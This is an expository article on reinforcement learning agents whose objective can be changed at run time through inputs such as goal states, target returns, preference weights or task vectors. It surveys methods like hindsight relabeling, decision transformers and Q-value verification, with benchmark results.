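# Changing a trained agent's objective at run time without retraining

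## What can be changed in an agent after training

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, the training software scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the program to earn higher scores. The finished program, usually called an agent, keeps doing whatever earned high scores in training, so an operator who wants something else normally has to retrain it. But designers have trained some agents to take the objective as an input, alongside joint angles or a camera image, so an operator can change the objective at run time without changing the neural network.

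Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026), in *PROMO*, trained one network to steer a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot that could already walk, under three competing aims: matching the commanded speed, keeping the body steady and using little energy. The network receives as input three numbers that add up to one and set the importance of each aim. When the researchers changed these from one third for each aim to 0.8 for energy, without changing the network's weights, the robot used between 11 and 30 percent less energy per metre, depending on the route and speed (averages of five runs per setting).

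### States, rewards and values

A *state* is the situation an agent is in at one moment. For the robot dog, this is roughly its joint angles, tilt and speed. An *action* is what the agent does next, which for the dog is setting a target position for each of twelve joints. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action based on the state. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) defines it as a mapping from states to probabilities over actions, since many policies choose partly at random. A real robot measures only part of its state, so its policy works from observations, often the last several together. In all the work relevant here, the policy is a neural network, and the network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Preference weights, such as the robot dog's three numbers, are different because they are supplied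 from outside the network.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action, and so defines what counts as doing well. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Researchers usually shrink later rewards using a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by 0.9, and the one after that by 0.81. Discounting gives earlier rewards more weight and keeps the sum finite when a run never ends.

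The *Q-value* is the return expected after taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. A good first action can still lead to a low return if the policy acts badly afterwards, so an action has no Q-value until the policy is specified. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the aim of reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

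### Why editing the reward does nothing

The reward function is used only during training. The agent acts, the software computes the rewards, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions with higher returns become more likely. After training, the robot runs the policy, which maps observations to actions without computing a reward. Changing the reward formula at deployment therefore has no effect on the robot's behavior. Mousa and colleagues also discard the critic, the second network that estimated returns during training, before they load the policy onto the robot.

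An operator can tell an ordinary walking robot to go faster or turn left, because speed and direction were inputs during training. But the operator cannot change how the robot trades off matching the commanded speed against using less energy or wobbling less. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit across conventional reinforcement learning, which ties each policy to a single reward function.

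The usual way to change an agent's objective is to train it again. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares policies for another robot dog, each trained with a different penalty for power loss. With a penalty coefficient between 3 and 4, the simulated robot used over 30 percent less power but matched a commanded speed of 1.5 metres per second slightly less well. This saving is about as large as the best on the Go2, though the robots and tests differ too much for a real comparison. The Solo12 operator, however, would have to choose a coefficient before training, or keep several trained policies and switch between them.

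### The objective input and its four forms

An *objective input* is the part of an agent's input that specifies what the agent should pursue, and an operator can change it without changing the network's weights. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) traces the idea to work by Schmidhuber and Huber in 1990 and 1991, in which extra input patterns encoded the task to carry out next.

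Adding an input is easy, but the network has to be trained on many objectives before it will use it. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method for preference weights, in which the software draws new weights for each episode, feeds them to the network, and scores the episode by them. The best action in a given state then depends on the input, so a network that ignores the input gets a lower return. Four forms of objective input recur in the literature, and they require quite different things from the operator.

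With a **goal state**, the operator supplies a situation for the agent to bring about, either as measurements or as an image. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows goals that fix only some dimensions of the state, so an operator could give a position on the floor and leave the joint angles open. The reward in that paper is −1 for every step until the agent arrives, which makes the fastest route the best one. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that any state can serve as a complete task specification, so nobody has to write a reward function for each new task. However, a goal state can't express preferences about how the agent gets there, such as using little energy.

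A **target return** is the score that the operator wants the agent to achieve. The decision transformer, a sequence model from 2021, is the best-known agent that takes one as input. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) counts a desired level of return as a kind of goal. This is mathematically fair, but for an operator a target return is very different from other goals, because the reward function stays as it was in training. The operator can set only how well the agent should do by that function, and so can request a mediocre score from a game-playing agent but not a different game.

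**Preference weights** let an operator change how a trained agent balances several objectives. The designer chooses a short list of rewards before training, and the operator sets their relative weights at run time, so one policy can replace several. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a robot dog that has to keep moving without dropping the loose boxes on its back. The researchers ran a single policy at 21 evenly spaced settings between these two aims, and one training run recovered behaviors comparable to those of several policies trained separately with fixed weights. The operator still can't ask for anything outside the list. For example, if none of the rewards covers noise, the operator can't use the weights to ask the robot to walk quietly.

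A **task vector** lets an operator give a trained agent a new reward, in principle even one that nobody had thought of during training. The operator supplies a reward function or scores a sample of states, and a short computation turns the scores into a list of numbers, z, which goes into the policy. In the method that *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) analyzes, the computation multiplies the learned description of each sampled state and action by its reward, then takes the mean. Producing a policy for a new reward on the spot is called *zero-shot reinforcement learning*. Di Ventura and colleagues define it strictly, excluding both fine-tuning (any further adjustment of the network) and planning (a search through predicted futures for new behavior), so the network must already contain whatever the agent does under the new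 reward.

### Training in a simulator or from a record

The source of an agent's training data affects which objectives it can learn to follow. In *online* training, the agent learns from the results of its actions as it acts. This nearly always happens in a simulator, because an untrained robot falls often. Mousa and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, each with its own preference weights, so that training covered every region of the input range.

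*Offline* training uses a fixed dataset, without interaction. The dataset records, step by step, what an earlier policy did, often without a particular task. This is cheaper and safer where no good simulator exists. But an offline learner can't try an action to see what happens, so if the dataset contains no example of a robot climbing stairs, the learner has little data on how to reach the goal "top of the stairs". Online training has a different weakness, because the simulator's floors and motors never exactly match the real ones.

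### A world with three states

Zheng and colleagues check their theory in a world small enough to work through by hand. The agent starts in state s0, where action a0 keeps it in s0, a1 takes it to s1, and a2 takes it to s2. It cannot leave s1 or s2. The discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose the reward is 1 for every step in s1 and 0 elsewhere, and arrives with the new state one step after the action, as in lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020). An agent that takes a1 collects 1 immediately and at every later step, for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that takes a0 first gets nothing for one step and ends up where it started. If it then heads for s1, it collects the same return one step later, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that takes a2 stays in s2 and gets 0 forever. The Q-values of a0, a1 and a2 are therefore 9, 10 and 0. (Zheng and colleagues multiply all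 values by 1 − γ, which changes their scale but not their order.) The Q-value of a0 depends entirely on the policy followed afterwards, and would be 0 for an agent that always chose a0.

Other rewards give other numbers. Each row below assumes that the agent acts as well as possible after the first step.

| Reward | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step in s1 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 per step in s2 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
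| 0.3 per step in s1, 0.7 per step in s2 | 6.3 | 3 | 7 |
| −1 per step until the agent reaches s1 | −1 | 0 | −10 |

An ordinary agent trained on the first reward learns only the first row. If its operator later wants it to go to s2, the stored 10 still points to s1. No one can repair the row by inspecting it, because the 10 is a sum that doesn't record which state the rewards came from. An agent with an objective input has, in effect, the whole table, and the input selects the row.

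All four forms have a counterpart here. A goal-conditioned agent receives "s1" and acts on the last row, which is the first row with 10 subtracted from every entry, so it leads to the same action. Preference weights of 0.3 and 0.7 select the third row. Under the first reward, the agent meets a target return of 10 by taking a1 immediately, and a target of 9 by wasting one step and then taking a1. A complete reward function for this world is three numbers, one per state, which could serve as the task vector without any processing. A robot has far too many states for that. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that the reward function becomes unworkable as an input in such cases, so it has to be compressed into a vector, which risks losing information.

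### Two tests for an objective input

The obvious test is whether behavior follows the input. De las Heras Molins and colleagues call this property controllability, the degree to which a change in preference produces the intended change in behavior, and they show that standard scores can completely fail to detect when it is missing. For example, an agent in the three-state world might ignore its input and go to s1 or s2 with equal probability. Over many runs, it produces the best possible outcome for someone who wants s1 and for someone who wants s2. Expected utility, a common score, is calculated using the best outcome for each preference found anywhere in the collection, so this agent gets a perfect score even though it takes half of its operators to the wrong state, which they cannot leave. To catch this, an evaluator has to pair each outcome with the input that produced it and check that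 more weight on an aim brings more of that aim.

The second test is whether behavior still follows the input when the input or the world differs from training. An agent that passes the first test may be of little use if it does so only for the inputs and surroundings it trained on. One could train on every row of the three-state world, but nobody can do that for a robot, so the network has to generalize to the cases it hasn't seen. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* examines whether a policy trained on nearby goals can reach distant ones when the world and sensors stay the same. The world can also change, most commonly when a policy moves from a simulator to hardware.

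The robot dog has so far been put through only part of this second test. Its response to the preference weights carried over from simulation to a real floor. But each of the three weights stayed between 0.1 and 0.8, both in training and in the hardware trials. An operator with a nearly flat battery might well set the energy weight to 1 and the other two to 0, a setting the network was not trained on.

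## Giving the agent a goal to reach

A goal-conditioned policy receives the current observation and a goal at every step. The policy, written π(a | s, g), gives the probability of each action a in state s when the goal is g. The network takes the state and goal vectors joined together as its input and uses the same weights for every goal. During training, the software picks a start state and a goal for each episode and keeps the goal fixed until the episode ends. The reward depends only on whether the agent has reached the goal, for example −1 for every step until it does and 0 afterwards.

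### One network for every goal

The idea goes back at least to *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993), which presented an algorithm for goals that change while the agent operates. The algorithm outperformed Q-learning, an established reinforcement learning method, in a simulated world with random outcomes. What it learned about one goal also carried over to others.

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) extended this to neural networks. Its network estimates V(s, g), the expected return from state s when the agent pursues goal g. These values form a huge table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, but training supplies only some of the entries. The software first finds a short list of numbers φ(s) for each state and another list ψ(g) for each goal, so that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives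 roughly the known value. One half of the network then learns to compute φ(s) from a picture of the state, and the other half ψ(g) from a picture of the goal.

Because the second half takes a picture as input, it can also produce a list for a goal that had no column in the table. The lists can be short. In a small grid world, seven numbers for each state and seven for each goal were enough to get the agent 90 percent of the way from random to optimal behavior on its training goals.

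### How a failed attempt becomes a successful one

An untrained agent almost never reaches its goal. If the reward only marks arrival, nearly every action earns −1, and the learning algorithm can't tell good actions from bad ones. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) illustrates this with a row of switches. Each action flips one switch, and the goal is a random on-off pattern. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that flips switches at random will practically never hit the right one.

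Their solution, hindsight relabeling, is easiest to understand with an example of four switches. All are off at the start (0000), the goal is to turn them all on (1111), and the agent has four steps. Suppose it flips switches 1, 3 and 4, then 3 again.

| Step | Switch flipped | New state | Reward if the goal is 1111 | Reward if the goal is 1001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1010 | −1 | −1 |
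| 3 | 4 | 1011 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1001 | −1 | 0 |

The agent failed to reach 1111, but it reached 1001, and the switches would have responded the same way whatever the goal had been. So the software stores the episode twice, once with the original goal and once with 1001 as the goal, and recomputes the rewards for the copy. In the copy, the agent reaches its goal, so the algorithm can learn that flipping switch 3 in state 1011 leads to 1001. It can then work backward to earlier states.

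The agent should not imitate the copy exactly, because flipping switch 3 twice had no net effect. The method therefore needs an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn from actions its current policy would not choose. Such an algorithm can discover the two-flip route to 1001 by combining this episode with others.

The final state is only one possible replacement goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues got their best results by relabeling each step with four or eight states picked at random from later in the same episode. With relabeling, the agent could handle 50 switches, compared with 13 without it. A simulated robot arm also learned almost perfectly to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to target positions, while the same algorithm without relabeling learned none of the three tasks. The researchers also tried the more obvious fix of rewarding the arm for moving the object closer to its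 target, but this failed on every task, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box.

They then moved the lifting policy to a real arm, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it in simulation with small random errors added to its observations, it succeeded in all five.

### New goals within the training range

A policy that reaches its training goals may still fail on others. A new goal may lie among the training goals, lie farther away than any of them, or be a familiar place that no trajectory in the data connects to the agent's starting point. These cases differ a lot in difficulty.

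Agents handle new goals best when those goals lie among the ones used in training. The pushing task drew its targets at random from a 30-centimetre square of table, so the arm hardly ever had exactly the same target twice, and it still succeeded almost every time. In a one-room grid world, Schaul and colleagues trained a network on a random half of all possible goals and found that its values for the other half were good enough to act on.

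Performance dropped sharply when the researchers left a whole region out of the training goals. They trained a network on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and tested it on goals in the fourth. It got 24 percent of the way from random to optimal behavior, give or take 8 points, even though its training had included the fourth room's squares as states. The researchers also made the task easier by giving the network the correct values to learn from, which a working agent has to estimate from experience.

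### Goals farther away than any in training

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* sets out conditions under which a policy trained only on nearby goals must also reach distant ones. The central condition is *planning invariance*, which means that the policy chooses the same action for a distant goal g as for a waypoint w on the best route to it, so that π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w). For instance, someone leaving a house for the station takes the same first step as someone going only to the front door.

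The proof repeatedly doubles the distance over which the policy is known to be optimal. Suppose that a policy acts optimally from every starting state for every goal within distance c. If a goal is up to 2c away, a waypoint halfway there is within c, so the policy acts optimally toward the waypoint. By planning invariance, it takes the same action toward the goal, so it is optimal up to 2c. The same argument extends this to 4c, 8c and so on.

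Distance here reflects how hard it is to get from one state to another, so it can differ by direction. For example, jumping off a ledge is easier than climbing back up. Distance must still obey the triangle inequality, d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g), so a detour through a waypoint can't be shorter than the direct distance. Designers can build this inequality into a network's architecture. A policy that always takes the action with the shortest remaining distance can be planning invariant.

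Planning invariance isn't enough by itself. A policy that acts at random is perfectly planning-invariant, since it ignores both goals and waypoints, but it reaches few goals. A policy also has to succeed at short trips everywhere, and real networks lose some accuracy each time the distance doubles. The paper therefore estimates η, the share of its success rate that a policy keeps when the distance doubles. On a simple navigation task, η was about 0.8 for CMD-1, which has the triangle inequality built in, and about 0.5 for methods that measure straight-line distance between learned vectors.

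If η stayed constant, a policy with perfect success at its training distance would succeed 41 percent of the time at sixteen times that distance with η = 0.8, and 6 percent with η = 0.5. The success rate falls toward zero as goals get farther away, even when η is at least 0.5 and the paper describes the policy's reach as infinite. Reach in this sense is a total over all distances.

A harder test used a simulated four-legged "ant" with eight controlled joints, trained on starts and goals at most 10 metres apart. Several methods reached some goals farther away, but none succeeded as often as it did within 10 metres. In tests at distances up to 50 metres, in a winding maze and with a simulated humanoid, CMD-1 again kept more of its success rate than a method with a standard architecture.

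### Why training on distant goals can backfire

Another option is to train on distant goals as well. Hindsight relabeling makes this easy, because any later state in a long recording can serve as the goal. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, found that training on distant goals can make a policy worse at reaching nearby ones.

Their experiments use *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a standard benchmark for offline training with 85 datasets from eight types of simulated environment. In some environments, a point, an ant or a humanoid has to cross a maze. In others, a robot arm stacks cubes or solves button puzzles. The agent learns from recorded movements without rewards. The evaluator then gives it five start-goal pairs per task and reports the average success rate. The goal is always a complete state, including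 every joint angle.

Because a policy can score poorly on a distant goal simply because the goal is hard, Zhou and colleagues kept the test the same and changed only the training goals. During the test, a planner with perfect knowledge gave each policy a series of ideal subgoals, always the same number of steps ahead. Some policies had learned by imitation, copying the recorded action when given a later state from the same recording as the goal. As their training goals became more distant, these policies got much worse at reaching even the nearby subgoals. Policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less, by an amount that depended on the algorithm.

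The explanation depends on *mutual information*, which here measures how much knowing the goal helps predict the recorded action when the state is already known. Suppose, for example, that the recorded agent flipped the four switches at random.

- If the goal is the state one step later, it reveals exactly which of the four switches the agent flipped, which is 2 bits of information.
- If the goal is two steps later, then a quarter of the time the agent flipped the same switch twice, and the goal reveals nothing. Otherwise it reveals the two switches but not their order, which is 1 bit. The average is 0.75 bits.
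- At three steps, the average is about 0.2 bits.

Zhou and colleagues prove that this quantity never rises with distance if the recorded behavior depended only on the current state. It falls wherever different paths merge, which happens when an agent corrects a mistake, like the double flip of switch 3, or when the order of the steps doesn't matter. For example, an arm can move three cubes into place in six different orders, and the final state looks the same. When the goal provides little information about the next action, the network can fit its training data almost as well from the state alone.

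Reinforcement learning adds a second source of information, because Q-values also distinguish good actions from bad ones. But this signal, too, weakens as the goal gets farther away. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 on arrival, wasting one step lowers the Q-value by 0.09 when the goal is two steps away and by about 0.0006 when it is 50 steps away.

To test whether trained networks neglect the goal, the researchers measured each policy's *Jacobian*, which records how much the chosen action changes when an input changes slightly. As training goals became more distant, the goal accounted for a smaller share of this sensitivity, whether the test goal was near or far. This is a simple failure of controllability. It differs from goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues something other than the goal it received. The Jacobian captures only small changes around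 a given input, so it doesn't directly measure mutual information.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, Sobolev bootstrapping, starts with a teacher policy trained only on nearby goals. An existing method, SAW, trains the main policy to imitate such a teacher's actions. Sobolev bootstrapping also trains it to match the teacher's sensitivity to the state, so that it responds to the same parts of the scene. The success rate rose from 4 to 30 percent with three cubes and from 40 to 57 percent with two. Sensitivity to the goal also rose, although the training didn't target it.

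Success improved most, from 18 to 74 percent, when three cubes were on the table but only one had to move. In the giant ant maze it rose from 73 to 87 percent, partly because the teacher's network was smaller than the main policy's. With a teacher of the same size, success was 80 percent. Training took about 1.6 times as long on cube tasks and nearly four times as long in the giant humanoid maze.

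*Three Steps at a Time* (2026) reports a result that fits the same explanation. Learning from short sequences of actions, rather than single actions, improved one goal-reaching method by 32 percent on average across 21 OGBench environments. Zhou and colleagues connect the improvement with the fact that a sequence of actions shares more information with the goal than a single action does.

### Familiar places that no recording connects

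Suppose one recording goes from the kitchen to the hall and another from the hall to the garden. No recording covers the whole trip from kitchen to garden, so an agent trained on both has to join the two pieces. Park and colleagues call this *goal stitching*, and point out that an agent needs it even when every recording is flawless. Hindsight relabeling alone doesn't pair a start in the kitchen with a goal in the garden, because it takes each new goal from the same recording as the starting state.

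OGBench has datasets for this purpose. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of maze data: "navigate" recordings go directly to goals, "stitch" recordings are fragments the agent has to combine, and "explore" recordings are very noisy. In the point mazes, a stitch recording crosses at most four cells, while a test can span the whole maze.

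In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) generate the missing goals. They first train a model that takes a state and an action and produces states the agent might reach later. The model learns partly from real later states in the same recording and partly from its own predictions about what follows those states. These predictions let a path that begins in one recording continue into another, so the model can propose the garden as a goal for an agent in the kitchen. The researchers then train a policy by imitation, with half of the goals real and half generated.

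Average success in the point mazes rose from 31 to 79 percent, and in the largest maze from 0 to 54 percent. When the researchers instead generated goals with a model trained only on real later states, which can't cross between recordings, average success was 37 percent, so most of the gain came from the new pairs. Success rose from 13 to 52 percent with a robot arm, and from 29 to 56 percent in ant mazes seen through a camera. In those ant mazes, however, an older method, HIQL, reached 69 percent without generated goals.

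### Current success rates

Zhou and colleagues compare eight methods on OGBench's "navigate" datasets for mazes and its "play" datasets for the robot arm. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the harder tasks, with a few easier ones for contrast.

| Task | Imitation | Best other earlier method | Sobolev bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant maze | 0 | 73 | 87 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 35 | 39 |
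| One cube | 6 | 72 | 86 |
| Two cubes | 1 | 40 | 57 |
| Three cubes | 1 | 4 | 30 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3×3 button puzzle | 2 | 95 | 15 |
| 4×4 button puzzle | 0 | 26 | 41 |

Some scores are low by design because Park and colleagues set the difficulty so that the best methods of 2024 would reach only 20 to 30 percent on at least one task of each type. Still, success rates fall sharply as the number of cubes grows, and no method is best on every task. On the smaller puzzle, an older method that learns Q-values beats the newest one by 80 points.

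An average success rate can also hide large differences between goals. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) gives separate results for the five start-goal pairs of a large point maze. One method succeeded 94, 0, 100, 3 and 44 percent of the time, so an operator who tested only the first and third pairs would have thought the agent reliable.

Scores for the same method can also differ between papers. QRL, which uses distances that obey the triangle inequality, scores 86 percent on the large point maze in Zhou and colleagues' comparison but 7 percent in *Recursive Value Learning*. Scores for three other methods differ by no more than six points between the two papers. The two groups probably set up QRL differently. A gap of a few points between methods doesn't mean much.

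### What a target state leaves out

Even an agent that reached every goal would give its operator only limited control, because a target state specifies only where the agent ends up. The robot arm in *Hindsight Experience Replay* received only a target position for a box, and it learned to move the box there by a mixture of pushing and rolling. If the box held glasses, the operator could not forbid rolling. A goal that specified the complete state would determine the box's final orientation, but the arm could still roll the box on the way, and the operator would have to supply every joint angle.

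Similarly, hazards affect the reward only if they stop the agent from reaching the goal. Agents in one of Schaul and colleagues' grid worlds learn to avoid lava because touching it kills them before they arrive. A wet floor that the owner would rather keep clean doesn't stop the agent, so crossing it has no effect on the reward. The operator could guide the agent around the floor with a series of waypoints, much as robot models such as π0.7 accept images of subgoals, but then a person or another program has to plan the route.

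A target state also can't express a rate that the agent should maintain. A humanoid can take a pose as its goal and hold it, because a pose is a single state, but walking at one metre per second for an hour involves many states. A state can include speed, but an agent would satisfy that goal by moving at the right speed for an instant, and in OGBench the episode ends at that moment.

Finally, the operator can't use a goal to set a trade-off. With a reward of −1 per step, the agent learns to take the fastest route, even when the operator would rather save energy.

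## Asking the agent for a chosen score

A return-conditioned policy takes a target return as its objective input, which sets how well the agent should score on a fixed reward function. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, suggest using such a policy for game opponents, so that a developer could train one opponent and set its strength for each player.

### Predicting actions from scores

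Many reinforcement learning methods predict the return that an action will bring. In 2019, Schmidhuber and, in a companion paper, Srivastava and colleagues proposed upside-down reinforcement learning, in which the network takes the desired return as an input and predicts the action.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, did this with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Training starts from recorded episodes. For every step, the software computes the *return-to-go*, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, without discounting. If the rewards in an episode were 2, 0 and 3, the returns-to-go are 5, 3 and 3. The software then writes out the episode as a sequence of returns-to-go (R), states (s) and actions (a):

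R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, R₃, s₃, a₃

The network's input is a window of recent steps, usually 30 in the Atari games, and it learns to predict each recorded action from what came before it. The training loss measures only how far the predictions are from the recorded actions, so it doesn't favor higher returns.

At run time, the operator supplies the first return-to-go, say 5. The network chooses an action, the agent receives a reward of 2, and the software subtracts it, so the next return-to-go is 3. This continues until the episode ends, when the remainder is 0 if the agent has collected exactly what the operator requested.

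Asking such a network for a high score is similar to imitating only the best recordings. Chen and colleagues compared the two on simulated movement tasks, where the decision transformer averaged 56.1 points and imitating the top tenth of the data averaged 56.7. The decision transformer did much better than imitation on Atari games when data were scarce. In Pong it scored 106, on a scale where a professional player scores 100, while imitating the top tenth scored 2.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that it also learned from the mediocre episodes.

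The transformer isn't always necessary. RvS (reinforcement learning via supervised learning), which Emmons and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a plain network whose only inputs are the current state and the target. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compares the two methods on four ant-maze datasets, where RvS scored 64, 70, 5 and 8 and the decision transformer scored 66, 51, 4 and 1. History matters more in Atari. When Chen and colleagues cut the decision transformer's context window to one step, its Pong score fell from 106 to 2.5.

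### What a score leaves open

Different behaviors can produce the same score when the reward combines several things. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner whose reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. It can get a low score by running slowly or by wasting energy at a higher speed. The target return doesn't specify which, so the agent will reproduce whatever behavior is in the low-scoring episodes in the data. Yang and Zhang suspect that these different ways of getting a low score are one reason their method follows low targets less reliably in some settings. An operator who wants to change the balance between speed and effort needs preference weights instead.

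Sometimes a target score can substitute for another objective. Yang and Zhang trained a policy on ordinary HalfCheetah recordings, then used it to track a chosen speed by converting each speed into a target return with linear interpolation. It averaged −142, where numbers closer to zero are better. The decision transformer averaged −765, and methods trained specifically for speed tracking ranged from −39 to −274. The conversion worked because a higher HalfCheetah score mostly means a faster run. It would not have let an operator control speed if the reward had been less closely tied to speed.

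### How closely scores match requests

In the first experiments, Chen and colleagues found that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task they tried, and almost identical in Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker.

Tanaka and colleagues tested this more widely. They requested seven evenly spaced scores between roughly the lowest and highest in each dataset, and rescaled them so that the lowest request was 0 and the highest 100. Across 12 datasets of simulated movement, the decision transformer missed its target by an average of 19.5 points. An agent that ignored the request and always scored 50 would miss by 29. On two of the datasets, the decision transformer did worse than such an agent would, missing by 37.

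The researchers traced the problem to the transformer's *attention*, the mechanism that sets how much each item in the sequence contributes to the next prediction. The weights add up to one, and in the network they examined, nearly all of the weight went to states, so very little information about the target was left by the time the network chose an action. In one test the agent kept collecting reward at a steady rate after reaching its target, so the remainder fell far below zero.

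An alternative, RADT, processes the targets separately from the states and actions. One component draws on recent targets, and another uses the target at each step to scale and shift the network's internal values, which helps keep the target from having too little effect on the output. The average error fell to 10.8 points. In four Atari games it fell from 67 to 21, although most of that improvement came from a single game, Qbert.

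Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that the network shouldn't receive the history of targets. The difference between two successive returns-to-go is the reward the agent received in between. If the observations and actions already show the agent's situation, past rewards add nothing, and only the latest target gives information about the future. Their network receives only that target, which is used to scale and shift the network's output just before it chooses an action. With a high target, its score on one dataset for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, rose from 68 to 99, and the average gain over nine datasets was about 10 percent.

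Wang and colleagues call the history of targets harmful as well as redundant, but their results support this only weakly. When they kept the original design and hid the old targets, scores changed by between −0.7 and +1.5 points, so nearly all of the gain came from the new way of feeding in the latest target. Tanaka and colleagues' results fit this reading. On all four tasks where they tried this, removing RADT's scale-and-shift component hurt it more than removing the component that looks back. Wang and colleagues measured only how high the agent scored, so their results don't show whether it would follow a request for a moderate score more closely.

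### Using Q-values to check the request

A decision transformer learns only which actions accompanied which scores, not the value of each action. Two recent methods add a network that estimates these values, called Q-values, and use it to keep the agent's behavior consistent with the target score.

Yang and Zhang's method, Q-ALIGN DT, trains the policy to choose actions with higher Q-values when the target score is higher. During training, it raises or lowers the target by a random amount and compares the actions the policy chooses before and after. If the target and the Q-value of the chosen action move in opposite directions, the method penalizes the policy. The penalty enforces only this ordering. The policy learns which actions lead to which actual scores through ordinary imitation of the data.

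The table shows root-mean-square errors, which count large misses more heavily than the averages above, on a scale where an expert scores 100. "Medium" data come from a partly trained agent, "medium-replay" data are everything an agent recorded while training to that level, and "medium-expert" data combine medium and expert episodes.

| Body and data | Decision transformer | RADT | Q-ALIGN DT |
|---|---|---|---|
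| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 30.9 | 50.2 | 17.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 29.2 | 25.2 | 12.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 19.8 | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 11.4 | 6.5 | 10.1 |
| Hopper, medium | 16.1 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 16.9 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 18.7 | 14.3 | 6.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 30.7 | 18.7 | 6.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 18.9 | 10.2 | 6.8 |
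| Average | 21.4 | 18.6 | 9.0 |

These errors combine failures to match reachable scores with requests that were too high to reach. Yang and Zhang's requests run up to expert level, which an agent trained on mediocre data may be unable to reach. On the HalfCheetah medium-replay data, Q-ALIGN DT's best score was 57. If requests were spread evenly from 0 to 100, an agent that matched every request up to 57 and scored 57 on the rest would have an error of about 16, so most of the measured 17.8 could come from requests that were too high. The same calculation for the decision transformer, whose best score was 37, gives an error of 29, close to the measured 30.9. Such requests may also explain why Chen and colleagues saw a nearly perfect match on the same kind of data while Yang and Zhang did not. Tanaka and colleagues, who kept their requests within the recorded range, measured an error of only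 7 on this kind of data.

Using Q-values doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow its target score more closely. Two earlier methods, QT and QCS, train the policy to prefer actions with high Q-values whatever the target is. They get higher scores than the decision transformer, but their average errors are 34 and 33 because they tend to score high even when the operator asks for less. Q-ALIGN DT scored higher than both when given a high target, so an agent can both follow targets well and reach high scores.

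The other method, Doctor, checks actions at run time (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*). The network proposes actions for many targets close to the requested one. A second part of the network, the verifier, estimates the Q-value of each proposal, and the agent takes the action whose value is closest to the requested target.

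In the world with three states, the first actions a0, a1 and a2 have Q-values of 9, 10 and 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the operator requests 9, the agent chooses a0, which wastes a step and earns nothing. The software subtracts the reward of 0 and divides by 0.9, so the new target is 10 and the agent chooses a1. If the operator requests 5, the same rule makes the agent waste seven steps before it takes a1, for a return of 4.8, the closest it can get to 5 by wasting steps.

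A real agent's Q-values are inexact, and its proposals don't include every possible action. Pei and colleagues prove that the gap between the requested score and the chosen action's true value is at most the gap for the best proposal plus twice the verifier's largest error. This bound covers a single step, so errors can still build up over an episode. In their tests, removing the verifier raised the average error from 16 to 26 points on HalfCheetah and from 12 to 29 on Walker2d. On Hopper the error rose only from 10 to 13, which is within the variation between training runs.

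Pei and colleagues also tried a simulated clinic, where the agent chooses treatments and the data imitate cautious doctors. They requested 40 and then 80 percent of the best recorded return. The decision transformer behaved almost the same at both settings. Compared with plain imitation, Doctor's clinical return was 22 percent higher at the lower setting and 65 percent higher at the upper one, with 52 and 40 percent fewer adverse events respectively. Doctor's return and adverse events were therefore both higher at the upper setting, a trade-off that an operator might want to make.

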